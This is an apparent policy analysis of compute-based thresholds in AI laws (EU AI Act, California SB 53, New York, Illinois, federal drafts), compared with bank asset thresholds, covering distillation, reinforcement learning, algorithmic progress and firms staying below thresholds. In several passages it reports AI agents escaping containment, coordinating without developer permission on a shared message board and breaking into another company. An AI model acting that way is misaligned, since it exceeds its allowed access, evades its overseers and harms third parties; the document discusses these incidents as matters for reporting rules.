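A compute count includes every operation in a training run but doesn't measure how much the model learned from each one. Developers keep finding ways for models to learn more from the same amount of compute. Kaplan writes that this algorithmic progress has driven recent gains in capability more than growth in compute has.

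One widely used way to reduce the number of training operations is to use only part of the model for each token. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations if every parameter is used for each token, which puts the model above California's threshold. If only 250 billion parameters are used for each token, training takes 2.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth as many, and the model is well below the threshold. The second model will usually be weaker than the first, but much better than one would expect from its operation count.

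Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model to about a third, which would let a developer match a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations by using about 10^26. backslashN considers this bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, since a training run that uses a third of the compute is still very large.

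Small developers may gain less from new training methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and far more in large ones. A start-up that copies a leading laboratory's method at a thousandth of the scale should therefore expect a smaller benefit, while developers already working near the threshold benefit most.

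The count also depends on how the chips store numbers. Older AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips perform more than four times as many, by Nesov's figures. The operation counts of two training runs that use the same chips for twelve weeks can therefore differ by a factor of two or four.

### Reinforcement learning

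The EU and the three states do count reinforcement learning, but they give each operation the same weight as one in pre-training, even though it can improve a model's abilities more. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI model that probably started from GPT-4o and was then trained in step-by-step reasoning. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

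Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. R1-Zero, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a cleaner case. It scored 10% on a difficult mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. That stage took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, so a regulator who saw only total training compute would have seen an increase of about 20%.

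Kaplan's article has figures for OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets them out:

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a much lower pre-training loss than the other three models, yet o1 and o3 both scored higher on the capability index. Pre-training results can therefore rank models in the wrong order of capability. The table reports loss rather than compute, so it can't show how many operations the gap in loss corresponds to.

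The effect was visible in the industry's overall trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, a pseudonymous writer observes that capability at the frontier started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025. The writer suspects the same cause, though the data for Anthropic are sparse.

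Reinforcement learning also depends on separate reward models, which score the attempts. To build one, a laboratory may have a model generate millions of answers, and Epoch AI finds that regulatory counts omit the compute this takes. OpenAI researchers credited a strong reward model with helping their system reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Lawmakers could give reinforcement learning more weight, for example by counting each operation as five, but nobody knows the right number. Epoch AI points out that the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on the quality of the base model and the reward model, so a weight that suited one laboratory's methods could be badly wrong for another's.

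### Teacher models and synthetic data

A developer can also make a small model strong through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train. More recently, Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

Regulators mostly leave out the teacher's training. They differ on synthetic data, the practice text that one model writes for another. The example below has invented figures:

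| Compute | Operations | EU count | Count under the revoked US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10^26 | No | No |
| Teacher writes the practice text | 5 × 10^24 | Yes, unless the text is public | No |
| Training the student | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Total counted | | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |

All the computation behind the student model totals 3.25 × 10^26 operations, thirteen times the EU's figure. The state laws list the model's original training and later changes to it, but don't mention the teacher model or the practice text.

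The compute used to generate practice text is usually the smaller omission. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, which relied on such data unusually heavily, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. Adding a quarter to a count of 2 × 10^25 operations does not bring a model near California's threshold. Some synthetic material is also hard to measure in operations. For example, the developer of Kimi K2, another Chinese model, used AI to write practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

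Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the smaller model's total would create a worse problem. A harmless translation model small enough to run on a phone would count as a frontier model if its teacher had been trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Developers routinely distil small models from large ones, so the rule would cover many harmless models.

A developer may also be unable to learn the total compute behind its model. Anthropic has said that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax could count its own training operations, but not those Anthropic had used to train Claude.

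Regulators who leave the teacher's compute out of a student's total are therefore relying on a threshold to cover the teacher directly. The EU's threshold can do this if the provider puts the teacher on the market there. In California, the developer would not have to publish a transparency report on the teacher as long as the model stayed inside the company, even if its students had millions of users.

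### Compute after training

No compute threshold in these laws counts the compute used to run a finished model. This omission matters more now that models can think for longer, search the web and run programs. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's o3 performs significantly better with tools than without them, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gets much of its ability from the software around the model. Neither the tools nor the software adds to the model's training compute.

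If a regulator added this later compute to the training total, the total would barely change, even if the agents had used that compute to break into a company. A model with 400 billion parameters performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, or 8 × 10^11 operations per token. If 700 agents each process a million tokens, they use about 5.6 × 10^20 operations. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens took 3.6 × 10^25, about 64,000 times as much.

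Pistillo and colleagues noted that running a popular model for all its users can take more compute in total than training it did. That total mostly measures popularity. A model that answers a billion questions about recipes would have a higher total than one that 700 agents use for a single attack.

Training compute also stays the same however many copies of a model run at once. The Hugging Face incident shows that large groups of agents can coordinate without their developer's permission. METR found that about 1,200 agents had reached a shared message board. Nobody has reported what a single agent could have done alone, so this count does not show how much the agents gained from working together.

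Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same model can therefore do far more work at once than it could a year earlier, with no change in its training compute.

### Research that never enters the count

Before the training run that produces a finished model, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates data, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went on the final runs for released models. Using stock-market filings and estimates of training compute, they put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies.

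These are shares of spending, and shares of operations would probably be less uneven because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The estimates for the two Chinese companies are also rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training figure, and without the Hailuo models the company's share falls to about 12%. Final runs were still a minority of spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

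It is reasonable to leave failed experiments out of a model's count because they add nothing directly to the finished model, but developers use the results to build it. A laboratory that has spent $4 billion learning which methods work can apply that knowledge to a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, and the count will be the same as for a beginner's first attempt of the same size. Denain and Wu add that a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. A count for each model can't reveal either situation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute between different kinds of work, which would show some of what the count misses.

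### What the compute threshold still does well

Training compute is still useful as a first filter, despite these problems. Epoch AI, which describes most of them, says compute has advantages that few other measures have, including that regulators can compare it across companies. It also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, California's threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

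The threshold also exempts smaller developers, including some that could easily afford to file a report. Denain and Wu's percentages for the Chinese companies imply that MiniMax spent about $32 million on final training runs in a year and Z.ai about $27 million. At the middle of the ranges they assume for chip prices and efficiency, 10^26 operations would cost roughly $250 million. At that price, each company's final runs for the whole year would add up to little more than 10^25 operations, about a tenth of California's threshold for a single model. But MiniMax and Z.ai are listed companies with research computing budgets of $141 million and $216 million.

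Total assets had a similar weakness at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), where they measured size but the danger lay in composition. The $212 billion figure was accurate, but it did not show that the bank had put uninsured deposits into long-term bonds. Likewise, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could be the result of a plain pre-training run on poor data, or it could be a distilled model with heavy reinforcement learning that hundreds of agents will share. SVB's examiners had its accounts and could see the composition once they looked, whereas a developer need not send California, New York or Illinois any comparable documents about a model below 10^26 operations.

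Supporters of SB 53 also defend it as a starting point. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that the state had designed the law to be updated as threats change. Ziosi and colleagues argue that lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime.

This is a reasonable defence of the compute threshold. Lawmakers knew the threshold would miss some models, and they had removed models below it from an earlier draft of the bill to meet objections. In 2025 they had little public evidence that a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could advance the frontier. They now have that evidence, but it came from an article a company published voluntarily, not from a disclosure the law required.

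The defence is weaker for the definition of an incident. According to the findings in AGORA's copy of the law, timely reports are essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". An agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company is a clear example of an emerging risk, and a law meant to gather evidence should require a report of it before anyone is hurt. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

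The Office of Emergency Services has a fair point that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. If it received a notice for every stolen password, it could easily overlook the important notices. But a definition of reportable incidents can exclude stolen passwords and still include a model that attacks another company on its own.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, also thinks the bill would have helped prevent such incidents. SB 1047 would have done less about capable models trained with little compute. In his veto message, Newsom criticised it for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", which he said could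 give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same limitation.

For now, the state's knowledge of incidents depends heavily on which companies choose to disclose them. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that other companies' silence did not mean they had no incidents to report. Meta disclosed its own incident within days.

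## How fast does a fixed threshold go out of date, and who can move it?

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered US policy in October 2023. As of December 2026, most of the Claude models released that year were below it, including some that had advanced the frontier. Bank thresholds go out of date too, but over decades, because banks grow by a few percent a year. AI developers need only a fraction of last year's compute to reach the same level of capability. Congress took almost eight years to raise the main US bank threshold. At the central estimate of AI progress, a compute threshold goes as far out of date in under three months as the bank threshold did over those years.

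### Growth in bank assets

Prices rise and the economy grows, so a typical bank's balance sheet gets larger even if the bank keeps the same place in its market. Suppose bank assets grow by 5% a year. A fixed dollar threshold then gets lower relative to the banks it sorts, and the time it takes to lose half its relative height is:

t = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 14 years

Congress set the $50 billion threshold for enhanced standards in 2010. If it had indexed the figure at 5% a year, the threshold would have reached $50 billion × 1.05^8, or about $74 billion, by 2018. The 5% is an assumption, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate. Congress instead raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 and let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to banks with at least $100 billion in assets.

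| Assumed growth in bank assets | Time for a fixed threshold to lose half its relative height | $50 billion from 2010, indexed to 2018 | Year the indexed threshold reaches $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | $63 billion | About 2064 |
| 5% a year | 14 years | $74 billion | About 2043 |
| 7% a year | 10 years | $86 billion | About 2034 |

For growth alone to justify raising the threshold from $50 billion in 2010 to $250 billion in 2018, bank assets would have had to grow by about 22% a year. At 5% a year, growth explains $24 billion of the $200 billion increase. The rest came from Congress's decision that banks of that size needed less supervision, which it could have made at any time.

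### Algorithmic progress

For AI, the matching rate is the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that this compute falls about sixfold a year. The time it takes to halve is then:

t = 12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 4.6 months

A capability that took 10^26 operations takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 a year after that. The tenfold gap between California's threshold and the EU's equals about 15 months of progress at this rate.

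To get this estimate, the researchers first had to compare old and new models, which is hard because weak models score near zero on difficult tests and strong ones get nearly everything right on easy tests. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a single scale, on which every model has a capability and every test a difficulty. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed a simple relationship:

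capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by using more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives e^1.77, or about 6.

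Ho and colleagues call the result "highly uncertain", mostly because a small change in k makes a large difference after exponentiation. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fall of about fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about twentyfold. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. They also made a second estimate from the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, and got ninefold.

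| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Halving time | What took 10^26 operations takes, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low end, most capable models | Never | 10^26 |
| 3-fold | Low end, best methods | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate, most capable models | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 9-fold | Central estimate, best methods | 3.8 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
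| 40-fold | High end, best methods | 2.3 months | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 50-fold | High end, most capable models | 2.1 months | 2 × 10^24 |

The first row is hard to believe, because Kaplan attributes more of the recent gains to better algorithms than to growth in compute. Threefold is a more sensible lower limit, and it matches Nesov's guess about the new methods of 2026. Even at that rate, a compute threshold loses half its effective value more than twenty times as fast as a bank threshold does at 5% growth.

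The estimate has two other limits for a regulator. The tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the compute needed to help someone make a pathogen may be falling faster or more slowly than sixfold. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, so their estimate doesn't measure how quickly developers can produce strong small models through distillation.

### Which way the errors run

As banks grow, a fixed asset threshold takes in banks it wasn't meant to cover. A banking group with $70 billion in assets in 2018 that has grown by 5% a year now has about $103 billion. That puts it in Category IV, although it matters no more to the financial system than it did then. This drift alone doesn't help a dangerous bank escape the rules. SVB was outside the enhanced standards until 2021 because Congress had raised the threshold, and it then grew past the new one.

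A fixed compute threshold leads to both errors over time. Developers spend more on training each year, so more models cross the threshold, including some that are well behind the best. Meanwhile, better methods let stronger models stay below it. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would add about 0.3 points of capability a year at a fixed amount of compute (range 0.1 to 0.5). The frontier as a whole has been rising by 0.55 points a year. A gain of 0.3 is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) and o1. By that estimate, the best model trainable with just under 10^26 operations improves by about that much every year and remains outside the state laws.

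A bank regulator who wants to correct for drift knows to raise the threshold, but an AI regulator could reasonably move it either way. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 to keep catching models of the same capability. It would have to rise to 2.1 × 10^27 to keep pace with the largest training runs, which have been growing about 4.6-fold a year. The higher figure is more than 700 times the lower one.

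According to Kumar and Manning (2025) in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, how a threshold should move depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute behind it or from its position relative to the frontier. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is about as dangerous two years later, because vaccines and hospitals improve more slowly than software. That is a reason to lower the threshold. But defenders against hacking can use the newest models to find and fix weaknesses before someone with an older model exploits them. Where they do, there is a case for raising the threshold.

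Lowering the threshold also has a practical limit. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 2.8 × 10^24 operations cost about $2 million in hardware, which many start-ups and some universities can afford. If a regulator kept lowering the threshold as the compute needed for a given capability fell, the threshold would stop exempting small developers after a year or two, and exempting them was one of the main reasons for using compute.

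### How many models the thresholds cover

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning published a forecast of how many AI models would be released. They projected the total compute developers would use for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by each date, with the 90% range in brackets.

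| End of year | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

More models pass a fixed threshold each year than the year before. In the median forecast for 10^25, the yearly additions are 22, 32, 40 and 48. If a regulator instead covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one, the number would stay at about 14 to 16 a year. Kumar and Manning think an agency might welcome that stability because it would help the agency plan its staffing.

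A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a similar figure using a different method, based on investment in the largest training run and the number of models near it. It forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. From its cautious scenario to its aggressive one, the forecast ranges from about 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. The cautious scenario assumes that companies finish the computing clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment.

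Both of Kumar and Manning's forecasts were close to public estimates in April 2025, but that was only a few months into the forecast period. The estimates put about 30 models above 10^25 operations, six of them released in the previous two months, and two above 10^26. A straight line between the forecast figures for the ends of 2024 and 2025 gives about 29 and 2 for that date. Their other check, which reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, is weaker than it looks because they had fitted the model to data from those years.

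Nobody outside the companies has a firm count for December 2026. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so a count depends on outside estimates, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that these are too high. Such errors matter a lot for the number of models above 10^26, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four can put a model on the wrong side of that threshold. They matter less for the number above the EU's threshold of 10^25, since a Claude model that turns out to have used 7 × 10^25 operations is still well above it.

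Both forecasts also count models, and the number with legal duties will be different. They draw on a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations, and only 156 of them qualified as notable. The database also counts a base model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry. The EU treats a developer's own later training in much the same way, but a second company that modifies a model heavily enough would count as another provider. The EU's rules don't cover models that nobody offers in the EU, which lowers the count. The state laws place most of their duties on companies, so a developer with ten covered models still writes one safety framework.

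Even so, the EU's AI Office will probably have to deal with many more models in 2028 than it does now. Kumar and Manning say regulators can either hire more people and require less of lower-risk models, or exclude some models altogether. Epoch AI says the choice is between coping with a large number of models and raising the threshold over time. Neither forecast counts the strong models that fall below the threshold, so a regulator who relied only on these forecasts would see a reason to raise it but none to lower it.

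### Who can move the bank thresholds

Only Congress can change the $250 billion threshold or the $100 billion floor beneath it, because both are in the statute. Congress set the earlier figure in July 2010 and replaced it in May 2018. It indexed neither the earlier figure nor the new ones. If the new figures had grown by 5% a year since May 2018, they would now be about $369 billion and $148 billion.

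Agencies can move the thresholds in their own rules more quickly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed changes in July 2025 and adopted them in November, and they took effect in January 2026. They raised the asset level at which an insured bank must have an annual independent audit from $500 million to $1 billion, and the level for a formal assessment of its controls over financial reporting from $1 billion to $5 billion. The FDIC also tied these thresholds to consumer prices, normally with an adjustment every two years, so it no longer needs a new rule for each adjustment.

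The $500 million audit threshold dated from 1993, and consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since then, so the new figure roughly restores the old one in real terms. Indexing the threshold to consumer prices would not fully keep it up to date, because bank assets usually grow faster than prices. If prices rise 2.5% a year and bank assets grow 5%, an indexed threshold falls by half relative to bank assets in about 29 years. That is slow enough for Congress or an agency to correct with occasional adjustments.

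Agencies have also raised thresholds, or proposed to, by much more than growth would justify. The Federal Reserve's threshold for form FR Y-9C has risen from $500 million in 2006 to $3 billion, whereas 5% annual growth would have taken it to about $1.3 billion. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its strictest risk-management guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion. The $50 billion threshold dates from 2014, and the same growth rate would have raised it to about $86 billion. As with the 2018 law, most of the proposed increase reflects a judgement about which banks need the guidelines.

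The main argument for automatic indexing is that when a threshold goes unchanged for many years, everyone agrees it is out of date, and officials who want lighter rules can raise it by much more than the correction requires. If Congress had indexed the $50 billion figure, supporters of a $250 billion threshold would have had to defend the whole increase above the indexed figure on its merits.

### Who can move the compute thresholds

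The European Commission has the most direct power to move a threshold. The AI Act lets it change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which amends technical parts of a law without a full new vote. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. The Act lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for a change.

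The Commission can move the figure in either direction, though the Act's stated aim is for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. That aim fits raising the threshold as the frontier advances better than lowering it as methods improve. If the Commission raises the threshold, it can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it. So far it has left the figure at 10^25.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department can't change the definitions itself. The legislature would have to pass a bill, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028.

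By that date, more than two years will have passed since California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at enactment will take about 1.8 × 10^24. If it falls threefold a year, the same capability will take about 8 × 10^24, which is still below even the EU's threshold. So even if the legislature acts on the first recommendation, the 10^26 figure will already be off by a factor of ten or more.

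New York and Illinois wrote the same 10^26 threshold as California into their statutes. If California changes its figure, developers will face different thresholds in different states until the other two legislatures follow. That may discourage each state from changing its figure first, since matching definitions let the three laws work as a common standard. The federal scheme is more flexible because the director of the National Security Agency sets the figure, but participation is voluntary.

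### Anthropic's threshold and Sacks's objection

A dispute over a federal AI law shows how hard it is to choose a figure when one correction would raise it and the other would lower it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would place duties on developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

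Anthropic accepts in the framework that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. It would automatically adjust only the $500 million figure, which would follow inflation. At 3% inflation, that figure would rise to $515 million after a year, while the compute figure could be wrong by a factor of six.

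In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called it a translation of those ideas into legislative language, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

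AI safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). David Sacks, a venture investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the compute threshold. He wrote in a post on 17 October that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

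Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had again called for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said that 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations of the leading models. A threshold that low would impose compliance costs on smaller developers, which the largest laboratories could bear more easily.

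The claim about start-ups is weak if the bill keeps both of the framework's tests. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties, however much compute it used. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI now meet both tests. But Anthropic had not published the full draft when the article appeared, and the spokesperson's statement doesn't settle whether every test in the framework is in the bill. If the drafters left out the second test, Sacks would have a much better case.

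Sacks did write "eventually", and that claim has some merit. A training run of 10^25 operations costs roughly $7 million to $25 million in hardware, depending on whose prices one uses. Any company that earns $500 million a year from AI can afford that, so the compute test excludes few companies that the money test doesn't already exclude. A software company that earns $600 million from AI products, mostly built on other companies' models, would be covered if it trained one mid-sized model of its own. More companies will be in that position each year, but they would be large businesses and nowhere near most of the companies in Silicon Valley.

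The claim that 10^25 is far below the frontier depends on whether "frontier" refers to the largest training runs or to capability. A factor of 100 is plausible for the largest training runs, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that two models would exceed 10^27 operations by the end of 2026. The gap is much smaller if "frontier" refers to capability. Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic disclosed that some models that had advanced the frontier used fewer than 10^26 operations, less than ten times its proposed threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have excluded those models, and 10^27 would have excluded nearly all models.

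Both sides have interests in the outcome. Sacks invests in technology companies, some of which could one day face the duties. Anthropic already does much of what its framework would require, so a law would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer, as 陈 argues. But Anthropic's proposed compute threshold is inconvenient for the company, because it would cover most of the Claude models that California's threshold leaves out.

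The evidence supports Anthropic's figure better than Sacks's objection to it, as long as the money test stays. A low compute threshold lasts longer as methods improve, and the money test exempts small firms. The two tests together can still miss a company with little revenue and a large training run. Company B in the earlier example, with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would not be covered unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Company A, with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would be covered if at least a quarter of its revenue came from AI.

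The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, uses a higher figure. It covers developers that train models above roughly 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the states apply their revenue test only to the heavier duties, whereas the House draft includes one in its definition of a frontier developer. Neither Company A nor Company B would have any of the draft's duties for frontier developers. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds a test based on AI development spending, which would cover laboratories that spend heavily but sell little, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

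The House draft would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. During that time, California could not make up for an outdated federal figure by lowering its own, and only Congress could change the federal statute. Three years is a short time for a bank threshold, which would lose about 14% of its relative height at 5% annual growth. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when the law passes would take less than 4 × 10^24 three years later.

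## Do banks and AI developers change what they do to stay below a line?

After Congress attached extra duties to $10 billion and $50 billion in assets in 2010, an unusual number of US banks held their size just under those figures. Since the 2019 rule, researchers have found a similar cluster below $100 billion. Few banks stay just below a threshold for good, and many eventually cross it by buying another bank. There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI developer keeping a model's training compute below a threshold to avoid the duties. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, because AI developers, unlike banks, mostly don't publish the figures that would reveal it.

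When duties begin all at once at a threshold, a firm just below it has a reason to stay there. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* calls such distortions "cliff" effects, but it also says that simple asset thresholds leave firms little room to arrange their business so that easier rules apply.

### How researchers detect clustering

There are normally fewer banks at larger asset sizes. Researchers fit a smooth curve to this pattern and compare the number of banks it predicts just below a threshold with the number they observe. Economists call an excess just below the threshold "bunching". Suppose the threshold is $10 billion, and the curve predicts 20 banks between $9 billion and $10 billion and 18 between $10 billion and $11 billion, but the real numbers are 26 and 12. About six banks have probably kept their assets below $10 billion to avoid crossing the threshold.

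Banks might cluster near a threshold simply because they like round numbers, so researchers repeat the comparison for the years before the rule and at round numbers where no duty begins. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found no cluster at $20 billion or $40 billion. At $10 billion, the ratio of banks just above the threshold to banks just below it fell from 1.09 before the Dodd-Frank Act to 0.42 afterwards.

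Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, uses a simpler method. The share of quarterly asset figures between $9 billion and $11 billion that were under $10 billion rose from 48% in roughly the five years before the Act to 77% in the years after it. There was no similar shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Banks just under the threshold also became less likely to cross it and stay above it for the next four quarters. Before the Act, 25 of 167 did so (15%), compared with 16 of 217 afterwards (7%). These totals count a bank once for every quarter it spends in the range, so the number of separate banks is smaller.

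Similar behaviour occurs at much smaller banks. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, examiners assess how well a bank lends in the communities where it operates. In 1995 regulators began to treat banks with more than $250 million in assets as large under the Act. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022), growth slowed by 4.4 percentage points at banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in assets the year before, and the effect appeared in the first year.

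### What the duties cost a bank

Clustering can also show how much the duties cost. A bank gives up some profit by staying small, and it will do so only if the duties would cost it more. For the largest bank that holds back, the two amounts are equal. Alvero and colleagues therefore derive the cost, as a share of annual profits, from that bank's natural size, meaning the size it would choose if there were no threshold:

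cost = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d), where d = ln(natural size ÷ threshold)

If the largest bank that limits its assets to $10 billion would otherwise have $11 billion, d is 0.095 and the cost is about 0.4% of profits. The bank gives up 9% of its assets but a much smaller share of its profit, because it needs fewer deposits and can pay less for them, which widens its margin on the assets it keeps.

| | $10 billion threshold | $50 billion threshold |
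|---|---|---|
| Added cost of crossing, as a share of annual profits | 0.41% | 0.11% |
| Natural size of the largest bank that holds back | About $11 billion | About $52 billion |
| Added cost after the 2018 law | About half as much | Almost nothing |

A bank with $50 billion in assets bears both costs. They come to $4.16 million a year if the bank earns an average profit of 1.6% of assets, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. Industry surveys had put the burden at 1.8% to 9.9% of profits. Banks have a reason to exaggerate in these surveys, but they give up real income when they limit their size to stay below a threshold. The estimate depends on a model of how banks choose their size and on the assumed shape of the smooth curve, although another curve gave similar results.

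Much of the cost of crossing $10 billion in assets comes from rules other than reporting requirements. A consumer protection agency examines banks above that size, and the fees they charge shops for debit-card payments are limited to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, about half the previous average. The 2018 law ended the stress tests for most of these banks but kept the fee limit, which helps explain why the cluster of banks just below $10 billion shrank but didn't disappear. AI laws have no equivalent of the fee limit, so banks' behavior at $10 billion is a poor guide to how strongly a developer would want to avoid a compute threshold.

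### Clustering at the 2019 thresholds

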